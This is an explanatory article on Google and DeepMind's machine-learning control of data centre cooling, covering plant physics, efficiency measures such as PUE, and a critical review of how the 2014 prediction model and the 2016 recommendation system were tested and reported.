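# Google DeepMind's machine-learning control of data centre cooling and how it was validated

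## Data centre cooling and what a test of its controller must show

A data centre is a building full of computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Almost all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, which pumps, fans, chillers and cooling towers must continuously carry outdoors. Google began applying machine learning to this equipment in 2014, and later brought in DeepMind, an AI laboratory it owns. Their work led to a controller that adjusts cooling equipment in working data centres under human supervision.

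Four main publications document this work. Google released the first, a white paper by an engineer on its data centre team, on 28 May 2014 (*Better data centers through machine learning*, 2014). That paper, *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (Gao, 2014), described a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, which predicted a site's energy efficiency. On 20 July 2016, *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced a system that recommended settings, which operators vetted and carried out. On 17 August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced a successor that sent its settings straight to the plant at several data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues,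 2022) reported trials of a closely related controller at two commercial sites, run with the building-controls supplier Trane Technologies.

### From the server to the cooling tower

Heat leaves a large data centre through a chain of loops, each of which transfers heat to the next. The textbook chapter *Data Center Basics* describes a three-loop arrangement common at large sites.

The first loop circulates air. Servers stand in rows of racks with a cold aisle in front and a hot aisle behind, and their fans pull cold air in from the front and blow warm air out the back. In Google's design, the warm air rises through a vertical duct into a space above the ceiling, passes over coils full of cold water, and comes back down into the cold aisle. Engineers call the unit that holds the coil and its fan a fan coil or an air handler.

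The water in those coils belongs to the second loop, the process water, which carries heat from the server hall to the chiller in the cooling plant. The chiller works much like a refrigerator. A refrigerant evaporates in one compartment, absorbing heat from the process water. A compressor then squeezes the refrigerant so that it condenses in another compartment and releases the heat into the third loop, the condenser water. The compressor needs a lot of power, and *Data Center Basics* identifies chillers as the largest source of cooling overhead.

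The condenser water flows to the cooling tower, where it trickles down over packing material while a fan draws outside air through. Some of the water evaporates, and the rest flows back cooler.

### When the weather can replace the chiller

The wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature that water can reach by evaporating into the surrounding air. In dry weather it can be more than 10°C below the air temperature. When it is low enough for the cooling tower to make water as cold as the server hall needs, the plant can bypass the chiller, move the heat through a heat exchanger instead, and switch off the compressor. The industry calls this free cooling, although the fans and pumps still use power.

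Whether the weather is cold enough for free cooling depends on how cold the process water has to be. NREL's *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, a handbook from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, considers free cooling best suited to climates where the wet-bulb temperature stays below 55°F (about 13°C) for 3,000 or more hours a year. It works best with chilled water of 50°F (10°C) or warmer. When the weather is cold enough for only partial free cooling, the tower can remove some of the heat and the chiller the rest, given the right piping. In hard frost, ice forms on the towers, so Google switches to dry coolers, which are closed-circuit radiators. Gao found that these use enough energy to make the site slightly less efficient again at the coldest outdoor temperatures.

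### Tower fans against chiller power

When the chiller is running, colder water from the tower reduces the power it needs, because the compressor has a smaller temperature gap to pump heat across. But the tower fans must turn faster to make colder water, and fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so running them 10 per cent faster takes about 33 per cent more power. The combined power of the fans and chiller is lowest at some water temperature, which changes with the weather, the heat load and the number of machines running.

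In the commercial trials, Luo and colleagues found that the engineers' rules kept the tower-water target fixed, while the learned controller set it lower on average. Total plant power was lower at the lower targets. The researchers compared a few moments selected for similar weather, load and chiller count, so the comparison illustrates the trade-off better than it measures the gain.

At one of Google's own plants, moving the same setting the other way saved energy. Gao reported a test in which the site supplied its server floor with water 3°F (1.7°C) warmer, partly by raising the target for the tower water. While the towers alone cooled the site, it saved energy equal to about half a per cent of what its computers used. The saving disappeared when the chillers were on, because this plant started them only once the towers were at full capacity, which left no fan power to save.

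The number of chillers running also affects power use. Luo and colleagues found that in mild weather, two chillers used more power than one at a load of around 200 tons, but less than one at 800 tons. A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW of heat removed. Fixed rules can capture some of this, but Evans and Gao argued for learning from each site's data, on the grounds that engineers cannot write rules for every operating scenario and a model tuned to one site may not suit another.

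### Setpoints and the two levels of control

A setpoint is the target value that a person or program gives a piece of equipment, such as a supply-water temperature of 44°F for a chiller. A local loop tracks this target by comparing a sensor reading with the setpoint and opening a valve or speeding up a pump until the two match. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google server floor where each air handler had its own loop, which regulated nearby air pressure and the temperature of the air leaving the unit. The on-site automation that runs such loops is called the local control system.

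Supervisory control chooses the setpoints and decides which machines run. Local loops cannot do this because each responds only to its own sensors. Lazic and colleagues described how independent air handlers could settle into a state where some did little while others ran at full capacity, and how supervisory software readjusted them. In most plants, engineers write fixed rules for supervisory control, an approach known as rule-based control. In commercial buildings, these rules are called the Sequence of Operations.

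The learned systems took over the supervisory job of choosing settings and left the local loops in place. Gamble and Gao described how, under direct control, the software read the plant's sensors every five minutes and sent back new settings, which the local control system checked against its own limits before applying them. This check blocks settings outside the limits but offers less protection against poor settings within them, because a local loop will track any setpoint that passes the check.

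### If cooling fails

Without cooling, a data centre may overheat within minutes, according to *Data Center Basics*. Operators therefore connect most of the mechanical cooling to backup generators, even though chillers and pumps can add 40 per cent or more to the generators' load. A tank of cold water delays overheating, but air stores very little heat, so a hall that relies on outside air warms especially fast after a fault.

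Overheating can slow servers down or damage them, as Lazic and colleagues noted. The usual limits come from ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, which recommends air of 18 to 27°C at the server's intake. It also publishes wider allowable ranges, including 15 to 32°C for the most sensitive of its main equipment classes. NREL cautions that manufacturers test whether equipment functions in these wider ranges, and that the ranges are no guide to its reliability. A controller that acts every five minutes might make only a few decisions between a failure and the hall overheating, so the fastest protection has to be in the local control system and the equipment itself.

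### PUE, PUE overhead and kW/ton

Google's announcements express savings in several measures, and the same improvement looks large or small depending on the measure. At a hypothetical site, the servers draw 3,500 kW, the cooling draws 350 kW, and everything else, including electrical losses and lighting, accounts for 175 kW.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Here that is 4,025 divided by 3,500, or 1.15. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead.

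PUE overhead is the part above 1.0. At this site it is 0.15, of which cooling accounts for 0.10 and the rest for 0.05.

The third measure, kW/ton, is the electrical power the plant uses per ton of cooling it delivers, so lower is better. The servers give off 3,500 kW of heat, about 1,000 tons, so the plant runs at 0.35 kW/ton. NREL considers 0.8 good practice and 0.6 better. Google's plants probably use less than 0.6, since *Data Center Basics* puts the company's cooling at under 10 per cent of computing energy, which is roughly 0.35 kW/ton or less.

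Now let a new controller cut the cooling power by 30 per cent and change nothing else.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling power | 350 kW | 245 kW | −30% |
| kW/ton | 0.35 | 0.245 | −30% |
| PUE overhead | 0.15 | 0.12 | −20% |
| PUE (and total energy) | 1.15 | 1.12 | −2.6% |

An announcement could accurately use any of these percentages, and Google's current figures can also be expressed in more than one way. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives a PUE of 1.09 across its large data centres over twelve months, against an industry average of 1.56, and describes this as about 84 per cent less overhead energy per unit of computing energy. Total energy per unit of computing energy is about 30 per cent lower. At a PUE of 1.09, eliminating all cooling energy would save at most about 8 per cent of the site's energy.

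PUE also changes for reasons unrelated to the controller. It is usually lower on a cold day than in summer, and it rises when the servers have less work. It also depends on what counts as overhead. *Data Center Basics* reports that Google once published a fleet PUE of 1.12 when a narrower definition of overhead would have given 1.06.

A subtler distortion arises because the electricity used by fans inside the servers is counted as computing energy, the denominator of PUE. In an NREL example, warming the intake air from 77 to 91°F (25 to 33°C) makes those fans spin 30 per cent faster and more than doubles their power. A warmer hall can therefore lower PUE partly by increasing the denominator, although the real saving in cooling is usually much larger.

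### Four questions for the evidence

The physics of the plant and the quirks of the measures suggest four questions to put to any test of a cooling controller:

1. Does the controller save energy?
2. Does it keep within limits in normal running?
3. Does the plant stay safe when equipment, sensors, weather or the controller fail?
4. Do the answers still hold after the model is retrained?

Energy is the easiest of these to measure, but it is still easy to get wrong. Gao found that the temperature and humidity of the outside air affected PUE more than any other input, with server load close behind, so a saving caused by a mild autumn can be wrongly credited to the controller. The best safeguard is an A/B test, which alternates two controllers on the same plant under similar conditions. A comparison with last year's records is weaker evidence, and a model's accuracy on past data does not measure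 savings.

The controller must keep within two kinds of limits. An action constraint limits the settings, such as a chiller target no lower than 40°F, and software can check it with certainty before sending anything. An observation constraint limits what the sensors read afterwards, which the software can only predict. A useful test counts how often the readings cross their limits under both the new controller and the rule-based control it replaces, because Luo and colleagues found that the old rules crossed some of the limits too.

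A controller's good performance in ordinary weeks is little evidence of how it will handle a failure. A fault that occurs on average once in five years has only about a 5 per cent chance of occurring during a three-month trial. Evidence about failures has to come from engineers deliberately cutting a sensor or a network link, from simulated faults, or from a long operating record that includes days when things went wrong. The fallback needs testing as well. When Luo and colleagues' controller found no setting that satisfied all its constraints, it handed the plant back to the rule-based control, which protects the servers only if the old rules can cope with whatever state the plant is in at the handover.

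Retraining complicates validation because it replaces the controller that the engineers tested. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far, so their trials measured a succession of slightly different controllers. They had reason to keep updating it, because scale builds up in heat exchangers, sensors drift, and a cleaning or recalibration can shift the readings overnight. But new data can also include readings from a faulty sensor, which then affect the next model. Last month's test results apply to that model only if someone checks it before it runs the plant.

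## Tests on past data: the 2014 prediction model

The earliest published evidence on Google's work is a test of prediction in Jim Gao's 2014 white paper. Gao trained a neural network to estimate a site's PUE from the weather, the server load and the state of the cooling plant, then measured how far its estimates were from the actual readings. Engineers used the network to estimate the effect of a change before making it, but the network did not control any equipment.

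Gao began the work as a "20 percent project", Google's term for work that employees do outside their official jobs. He learned the method from a course by the Stanford professor Andrew Ng, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* (2014). Google released the results itself, and its research site lists Gao's paper without naming a journal or conference.

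### The network and its data

The network had 19 inputs:

| Group | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Computing load | Servers; the campus network room |
| Weather | Wet-bulb temperature; ordinary air temperature; relative humidity; enthalpy (the air's total heat content); wind speed; wind direction |
| Machines running | Process-water pumps; condenser-water pumps; cooling towers; chillers; dry coolers; chilled-water injection pumps |
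| Average pump speeds | Process-water pumps; condenser-water pumps |
| Setpoints | Temperature of the water leaving the towers; temperature of the injected chilled water |
| Heat exchangers | The remaining temperature gap between the two water streams |

Only two of these are setpoints, although operators or fixed rules also decide how many machines run. Gao advised against using the cold-aisle temperature as an input because it results from more basic settings, such as the tower-water temperature.

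The data consisted of 184,435 samples taken at five-minute intervals, or about 21 months of readings, which Gao rounded to two years. He scaled each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its range. The inputs then passed through five hidden layers of 50 units each. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes the sum z through the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The whole network has about 11,000 weights.

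Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over hundreds or thousands of rounds to reduce a cost:

J(θ) = (1/2m) [ Σ (estimated PUE − measured PUE)² + λ Σ θ² ]

Here m is the number of training samples and θ the weights. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit noise. Gao set λ, the strength of that penalty, to 0.001. He trained the network on 70 per cent of the samples, about 129,000, and kept the other 30 per cent for tuning and testing. On the test data, the estimates differed from the measured PUE by 0.004 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

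The network predicted only PUE, so its predictions would not have shown whether a setting that looked efficient would leave the servers too warm. For the 2016 recommendation system, DeepMind (2016) added ensembles (groups of networks trained on the same task) to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour.

### What "99.6 percent accurate" means

Google announced that the models were "99.6 percent accurate in predicting PUE". The figure comes from dividing the error of 0.004 by a PUE of about 1.1, which gives roughly 0.4 per cent. But every PUE includes the same 1.0, so the network had to predict only the overhead of 0.1, and an error of 0.004 is 4 per cent of that.

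The percentage also makes very simple predictions look better than they are. At a site where PUE always stayed between 1.08 and 1.12, someone who guessed 1.10 every time would be at least 98 per cent accurate by the same measure.

R², the share of the variation in PUE that a model accounts for, is a more informative figure. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. *A Bidirectional Gated Recurrent Unit Model for PUE Prediction in Data Centers* (Kannan, Trivedi and Srinivasan, 2025) cites a later neural network, by Hu and colleagues, with an average error of 0.0026 and an R² of 0.65. Its error was smaller than Gao's, but it left about a third of the variation unexplained. Gao gave no R² and no comparison with a simpler model, so it is unclear how much of his low error was due to the network and how much to PUE rarely varying much.

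Gao also reported that the error generally grew when PUE rose above 1.14, because the training data contained few such readings. His curves associate high PUE, and therefore high overhead, with warm, humid weather and lightly loaded servers.

Gao expected more data to improve accuracy in this range, but that probably depends on what the new data contain, because a controller that keeps making the same choices produces more data about the same conditions. *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024), a study of heating and cooling in buildings, reports that a model trained on 3.42 years of data from a rule-based controller had errors more than ten times higher in conditions that the data seldom covered. The error persisted with training records of up to 1,200 days, which the paper attributes largely to bias in the data.

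### The shuffled split

Gao shuffled the samples before dividing them so that neither part would contain mostly newer or older readings. PUE follows the seasons, so a network trained on winter readings and tested on summer ones would do badly for lack of relevant data.

However, shuffling also puts samples taken minutes apart on opposite sides of the split. The weather, load and PUE at 14:05 are usually almost the same as at 14:00 and 14:10. If 70 per cent of the samples are randomly chosen for training, about 91 per cent of the rest will have a training sample five minutes before or after them, and nearly all will have one within 15 minutes. A network can then score well by reproducing values from a few minutes away, but it will have no such values to draw on when predicting PUE for the next month.

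Researchers call this leakage, because information about the test data gets into the training data. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that random splits of time series are likely to give over-optimistic results. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 reviews that documented errors affecting 329 papers across 17 fields, and found leakage in every field.

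The effect can be large. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues predicted a Canadian icebreaker's fuel use from records taken once a second in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026). Two models built from decision trees had R² values of 0.99 and 0.98 on a random split. When they split the same records by date, the values fell to −0.36 and −0.10, which is worse than always predicting the average.

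Gao's network was probably affected less than this. His samples were five minutes apart instead of one second, and a network with 11,000 weights has limited capacity to memorise 129,000 samples. The ship study included no neural networks, and its simpler linear models did better on the split by date. Gao's error on a new season would still probably have exceeded 0.004, though his published figures give no way to estimate by how much.

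Gao could have tested for this without giving up seasonal coverage. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) recommends assigning whole days or weeks to either the training set or the test set, or retraining at regular intervals and testing each version on the period that follows. It also suggests reserving a full final year for testing, but that would have left him only about nine months for training. He plotted predicted and actual PUE for one summer month but did not say whether the training set included readings from that month.

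### Changing one input at a time

To find better settings, Gao ran a sensitivity analysis, varying one input of the trained network at a time, holding the other 18 constant, and plotting the estimated PUE.

Most of the curves agreed with the physics. PUE fell steeply as server load rose to about 70 per cent of its maximum, then levelled off. Running more chillers raised PUE, because each chiller is less efficient when lightly loaded. Running more cooling towers lowered it, because two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed for roughly a quarter of the power. Raising the target temperature for the tower water also lowered PUE by slowing the fans.

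Gao wrote that "all test results have been verified empirically", but he published measurements from a deliberate change for only one of these curves, the one for the tower-water target. For server load and wet-bulb temperature, he pointed to Google's operating history. That history is a useful check on the curves' shape, but it is the same kind of data the network learned from.

Holding everything else constant also creates situations that cannot occur in a real plant. Wet-bulb temperature, air temperature, humidity and enthalpy depend on one another, so one cannot change while the other three stay fixed. The same problem affects settings. Warmer tower water may cause pumps to speed up or another chiller to start, and a curve that holds the pumps and chillers constant leaves out the extra energy they would use. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that curves of this type show only the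 direct effect of a change, with all other variables held at their earlier values.

Estimating even the direct effect requires an assumption. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that such a curve estimates a causal effect if the other inputs meet the back-door criterion. Roughly, this means that they account for everything that influences both the setting and the outcome, and that none of them is a result of the setting. Gao's inputs probably fail the second condition, because pump speeds and the number of machines running can respond to the temperature targets.

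### Three uses in working data centres

Gao described three cases in which staff used the model. Only one of them tested a predicted effect against measurements.

The model predicted that raising the target temperature for the tower water by 3°F would cut PUE by about 0.005. Staff then raised this target and the one for the injected chilled water, so that the server floor received water 3°F warmer. Gao compared three weeks at the higher temperature with a year and a half at the lower one, keeping only periods with similar server load and wet-bulb temperature. Average PUE was about 0.005 lower, as predicted, when the towers ran without the chillers, but there was no such difference when the chillers were running.

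This is the best evidence in the paper, because the prediction came before the measurement and could have turned out wrong. A cut of 0.005 is also worthwhile, since it removes about 5 per cent of the overhead at a PUE of 1.1. But the comparison is weaker than an A/B test, because all the warm-water data came from a single three-week period, and matching on load and wet-bulb temperature cannot remove the effect of a recent cleaning, a repair or a change in some other setting. Gao gave no margin of error and did not say how many hours of data were left after matching. Engineers would also have expected a cut from the fan physics, so the result tests the predicted size of the effect more than its direction.

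Kannan and colleagues cite a gain of the same size at Tencent's data centre in Tianjin, where a sensitivity analysis with a neural network led to a PUE reduction of 0.005, equivalent to about 1,500 MWh a year.

**Faulty gas readings.** In 2011 Google decided to count natural gas in its PUE figures and installed automatic meters at each site. Some meters sent one pulse per 1,000 cubic feet of gas, while others sent one per cubic foot or one per hundred, and confusion over the units produced false readings. Local staff noticed because the reported PUE exceeded the predicted value by 0.02 to 0.1 whenever the site used gas. These gaps were 5 to 25 times the network's average error, so even a much less accurate model would have revealed the problem. The case is good evidence for using the network as an alarm, which only requires it to predict normal operation.

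**A temporary drop in load.** During an electrical upgrade, one site moved about 40 per cent of its server traffic elsewhere for several days to protect workers. Lower load normally raises PUE. The team simulated alternatives with the model, combined the results with local expertise, and chose new settings that reduced PUE by about 0.02 compared with the previous configuration. This is four times the saving from the warmer water, but it is harder to attribute to the model, because experienced operators would also have switched off some machines when the load fell, and Gao did not report what they would have chosen unaided. He also did not say whether the PUE for the previous configuration was measured at the reduced load or simulated.

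### Why accurate prediction is not enough to choose a setting

A controller needs to compare the PUE that different settings would produce under the same weather and load. Past data show only the results of the settings the plant actually used, so a model can predict those results very well and still be wrong about the alternatives.

Past data can fail to separate the effect of a plant's settings from the effect of the weather, because the plant chooses its settings according to the weather. Suppose the overhead y depends on the weather w and a setting u, so that y = aw + bu, and the plant's rules always make the setting proportional to the weather, u = kw. Every reading then satisfies y = (a + bk)w, so the sum a + bk can be calculated from the data, but a and b cannot be calculated separately. A model that gives the weather a coefficient of a + bk and the setting a coefficient of zero predicts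 exactly as well as the correct one, even though it treats the setting as having no effect. Testing it on more data collected under the same rules would not expose the mistake, even with a perfect split between training and test periods.

Real plants are less rigid because operators intervene and rules change, and a model can learn from that variation. Gao did not report how much the tower-water target varied in his training data. He acknowledged that different sets of weights can give the same predictive accuracy, and he left it to the analyst and the operator to judge the model's predictions.

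A model can forecast normal operation accurately and still fail to predict the effect of a control change, as *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) showed in simulation. The researchers gave a large pretrained forecasting model 21 days of normal data from a simulated house with a heat pump. The model predicted the room temperature closely, but when they raised or lowered the planned supply-water temperature by a constant 6°C, it predicted almost no effect on the room. A longer record of normal operation reduced the forecasting error but did not correct the predicted response. That response became much more accurate once the data included deliberate, varied changes to the water temperature. Even without those changes, a simpler linear model recovered a significant part of the effect from the same 21 days of data.

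In *ThermoForce*, Wang (2026) found a similar mismatch in simulated buildings. In a cold climate, the model with the lowest forecasting error had almost twice the error of Wang's own model when predicting the effect of a changed thermostat setting. Luo and colleagues found the same problem with data from a real plant. Their model, trained on data collected under rule-based control, had low prediction error, but its predictions often did not depend on its action inputs.

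Past data can test a model better if they include changes to the cooling settings. Zapata Gonzalez, Meyer and Müller (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Data-Driven And Theory-Driven Modelling*, simulated a data centre for two years and changed its cooling setpoint about 16 times. They trained models on the first year, then scored them on the whole second year and separately on the periods just after a setpoint change. Gao published only an overall error, which would have mostly reflected normal operation.

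His warm-water trial is therefore better evidence of the model's value for control than the 99.6 per cent figure, although it tested only one change to the water temperature at one site. The predicted saving of 0.005 was barely larger than the average error of 0.004 on a single reading. Random errors of that size largely cancel over thousands of readings, but an error that comes from confusing the effect of cool weather with the effect of a setting recurs every time.

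In 2014 Google had people check the model's recommendations before applying them. Joe Kava, its vice president of data centres, said at a conference that May, "I still want our engineers to review the recommendations," as Data Center Knowledge reported. An engineer who knows the plant can reject a recommendation that contradicts the physics, but would find it much harder to spot a useful one whose predicted saving is twice the real saving.

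## The 2016 recommendation system and its live on/off test

In the months before July 2016, DeepMind researchers joined the Google team that had been applying neural networks to cooling since 2014. Together they built a recommendation system, tested it at a working data centre, and reported that it cut cooling energy by 40 per cent. In his 2014 paper, Gao had tested predictions against past data and measured the effect of one change in water temperature. The new test compared the same plant with and without the software's advice. This is much better evidence of a saving, but Google published only one graph and a few percentages from the test.

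### From sensor readings to a recommendation

Evans and Gao outlined the design in their announcement. Six months later they and four colleagues applied for a patent, and the application, *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2018), fills in many of the steps. It often lists several alternatives, so it does not settle exactly what ran at the test site. Together, the two accounts suggest this sequence:

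1. The software reads the state of the plant, including temperatures, power, pump speeds, setpoints and which machines are running. It can also take in the weather and weather forecasts.
2. It draws up a list of possible combinations of settings. One example in the patent application combines a cooling tower setpoint of 68 degrees, a bypass valve position of 27 degrees, a condenser-water pump speed of 500 rpm and ten running cooling units.
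3. For each combination, one ensemble predicts the temperature over the next hour and another predicts the pressure. The software discards any combination that it expects to break an operating limit.
4. A third ensemble predicts the average future PUE for each remaining combination. It might contain ten networks, each of which has learned from a different random sample of the site's records, so their predictions differ somewhat.
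5. The software merges those predictions into one score per combination, for example by averaging them, and recommends the combination with the best score.
6. An operator decides whether to accept the recommendation and then changes the settings.

The announcement describes using temperature and pressure predictions to check the PUE model's recommendations, whereas the patent application puts this check first. The order does not affect the final choice as long as the software tries the next-best combination whenever it rejects one.

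This design fixed some weaknesses of Gao's 2014 model. That model estimated PUE at the moment of the readings, while the new ensemble predicted it some time ahead (the patent application suggests an hour) to account for delayed effects. The software also compared combinations of settings, whereas Gao had varied one input and held the other 18 constant. The temperature and pressure ensembles gave some protection against saving energy by letting the servers get too warm.

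The training data were still a weak point because all three ensembles learned from past operating records and, like Gao's network, could confuse the effect of a setting with the effect of the weather. Such an error in the temperature ensemble could let an unsafe combination through. Evans and colleagues describe retraining the PUE networks on the results of adopted recommendations, which should gradually correct such errors, at least for the kinds of settings the software recommends.

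### Who changed the settings

In 2018, Gamble and Gao wrote that operators had vetted the recommendations and carried them out. Early press coverage gave a different impression. A Bloomberg story from the day before the announcement, Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016), described a DeepMind system "in control of parts of its data centers". It quoted DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying, "It controls about 120 variables in the data centers."

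The 2018 account is more convincing, because the new development that year was that operators no longer had to carry out the changes. Hassabis's 120 variables may have included sensor readings as well as settings. The patent application's example combination has only four settings, and the later controller that Luo and colleagues tested in commercial buildings had 12 settings and 50 sensor inputs.

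Operators told Google that they had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that carrying out its recommendations required too much effort and supervision. At one recommendation an hour, the example interval in the patent application, they would have had 24 a day to check, each with several settings to adjust.

The 2016 test measured the software and the operators together, and Google did not publish how many recommendations the operators rejected, or why. If they rejected the worst ones, they deserve part of the credit for the result. A successful test is therefore only indirect evidence of how the software would perform if it ran the plant itself.

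### One site and one published day

Evans and Gao wrote that they deployed the model "on a live data centre", which they did not name. They published a graph of PUE over what they called a typical day of testing, marked to show when they turned the recommendations on and off. The word "typical" implies that the test lasted more than a day, but they did not say how long it lasted, what season it took place in, how many times they turned the recommendations on or off, or how many hours the data centre ran in each mode.

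DeepMind's site carries the same post under the title *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), with a text description of the graph for readers who cannot see it. According to that description, which gives no values, PUE drops sharply when "ML Control" comes on and stays low, then jumps back to a higher and more erratic level when it goes off.

The graph has no numerical scale either, judging by readers' complaints when the technology site New Atlas reprinted it in *DeepMind AI slashes cooling costs at Google's data centers*. One reader asked how a graph without axes could show more than that "something got slightly lower". Another said he was only guessing that the scale ran from 1.0 to about 1.21, a figure he had found for Google's PUE in 2008.

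Without a scale, the graph shows the direction and timing of the change but not its size. If the vertical range is narrow, a drop of 0.02 could fill most of the picture. People outside Google cannot recalculate the 40 per cent figure from the graph, so they have to take the company's word for it.

### What the switching controls for

Switching the recommendations on and off at one site keeps the building, machines, meters and definition of PUE the same. Within a day, the season and the condition of the equipment also stay the same. The test changes the settings deliberately, whereas Gao's historical data contained few deliberate changes. Even if the networks had misjudged the effect of a setting, the meters would have recorded the real effect.

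The return to a higher PUE is especially useful evidence. Weather and load can lower PUE at any time, but they are unlikely to cause an abrupt drop just as the recommendations are turned on and an equally abrupt rise just as they are turned off. If the published day is representative, the recommendations very probably reduced PUE at that site, though the size of the reduction is harder to determine.

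Weather could have skewed the comparison. If the recommendations ran on cool nights and the normal settings ran on warm afternoons, the test would overstate the saving, and the reverse schedule would understate it. Analysts usually correct for such differences. EVO, which publishes a widely used protocol for verifying energy savings, defines an adjusted baseline as the original energy use modified to account for changes between the periods. Evans and Gao did not say whether they had adjusted their figure.

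A change in server load would also shift PUE, but this is probably a smaller problem here than in an office or shopping centre. Luo and colleagues describe cooling demand in Google's data centres as relatively stable.

Water and concrete store heat, so some of the cooling needed in one period can carry over to the next. Suppose a plant's pipes and storage tank hold 500 tonnes of water, and the new settings let this water warm by 2°C over four hours. The water absorbs about 1,160 kWh of the 14,000 kWh of heat that servers drawing 3,500 kW give off in that time. If the normal settings cool the water back down over the next four hours, the plant removes about 15 per cent less heat in the first period than in the second. A quick comparison would show this as a saving, even though the plant had only postponed the work.

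Settings can look efficient at first but use more energy later, and Evans and colleagues give this as a reason for training the networks to predict PUE half an hour, an hour or longer after a change. These predictions help the software choose better settings, but the on/off test needs a separate safeguard against delayed effects, such as longer periods or leaving out the readings just after each switch. Luo and colleagues later alternated whole days in their trials.

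Once the operators had learned to spread the load over more machines, they might have kept doing so with the recommendations off, which would make the measured saving too small. They also knew which mode the plant was in, and may have watched it more closely when the recommendations were on.

Google chose the day and site of the test. A plant that runs on its towers alone in spring has different savings available from one that needs its chillers in August, as Gao's warm-water trial had already shown. Evans and Gao also reported that the system "produced the lowest PUE the site had ever seen", but they did not give the conditions. This result would be more impressive on a humid summer afternoon than in cool weather with busy servers.

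The published results also leave out the temperature and pressure readings. A plant can cut its cooling energy by letting the server hall run warmer, and readers can't tell from a PUE graph whether it did that or cooled the hall more efficiently. Evans and Gao explained how the software was meant to stay within the temperature and pressure limits, but they did not report how often the readings crossed them with the system on or off.

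### What 40 per cent and 15 per cent mean

The announcement opens by giving 40 per cent as the maximum reduction in Google's cooling energy ("by up to 40 percent"), but below the graph it says that the system could "consistently achieve a 40 percent reduction", which would make 40 per cent the normal result. Both could be true if the test site reliably reached 40 per cent and other sites saved less, but the post mentions only one test site. In 2018 Gamble and Gao reported average savings of around 30 per cent for the direct-control system that followed.

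The post equates the 40 per cent cut in cooling energy with a 15 per cent cut in PUE overhead, and from these two figures it is possible to work out how much of the overhead was cooling. Let c be cooling's share of the overhead. If everything else stays the same, then

0.40 × c = 0.15, so c = 0.375.

Cooling therefore made up about 37.5 per cent of the overhead, and electrical losses and other uses made up the rest. Because the published figures are rounded, cooling's share could be anywhere from about 36 to 39 per cent.

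The effect on the whole building depends on the site's PUE, which Google did not publish. Divakar (2016), an editor at the trade publication Electronics Cooling, gave the company's average that year as 1.12. A site with that PUE would use 12 units of overhead energy for every 100 units of computing energy:

| Energy per 100 units of computing | Recommendations off | Recommendations on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
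| Cooling | 4.5 | 2.7 | −40% |
| Other overhead | 7.5 | 7.5 | none |
| All overhead | 12.0 | 10.2 | −15% |
| Whole building | 112.0 | 110.2 | −1.6% |

PUE falls from 1.12 to about 1.10, and the building's total energy use falls by about 1.6 per cent. This is still a large gain for a change of settings. The 0.018 drop in PUE is more than three times the drop Gao measured when staff warmed the water in 2014.

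The 4.5 units of cooling energy correspond to roughly 0.16 kW/ton, far below the 0.6 kW/ton that NREL rates as better than good practice. At that level, the cooling towers would probably have provided most of the cooling without the chillers. If the chillers were carrying much of the load, the site's PUE was probably well above 1.12.

A 15 per cent cut in overhead reduces total energy use by 0.15 × (P − 1)/P, where P is the starting PUE. At a PUE of 1.2, that is 2.5 per cent. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the system had cut power use in the data centres by "several percentage points". If "several" means at least three, the site would have needed a starting PUE of at least 1.25, which would have been unusually high for Google.

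### How the 15 per cent became a saving in total energy

Much of the press mistook the 15 per cent cut in overhead for a cut in overall energy use. eWeek's *Google Taps AI to Cut Energy Used to Cool Its Data Centers* (2016) reported that Google had reduced "overall energy usage by 15 percent", and ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI* made the same claim. At a PUE of 1.12, overhead accounts for only 10.7 per cent of the building's energy, so a 15 per cent cut in the total would also require reducing the computing energy.

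Data Center Dynamics reported a 15 per cent improvement in PUE itself, and Silicon UK's *Google Uses DeepMind AI To Slash Data Centre Energy Use* extended the reduction to each of Google's data centres. But 15 per cent off a PUE of 1.12 would be 0.95, below the minimum possible value of 1.0. The largest claim was in a New Atlas caption, which said the data centre's power consumption had fallen by 40 per cent.

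The confusion may have begun with Google. The Bloomberg story attributes the phrase "a 15 percent improvement in power usage efficiency, or PUE" to a company statement. The post, published a day later, correctly gave the figure as a share of the overhead. ACHR News, a trade paper for heating and cooling contractors, kept to the post's wording.

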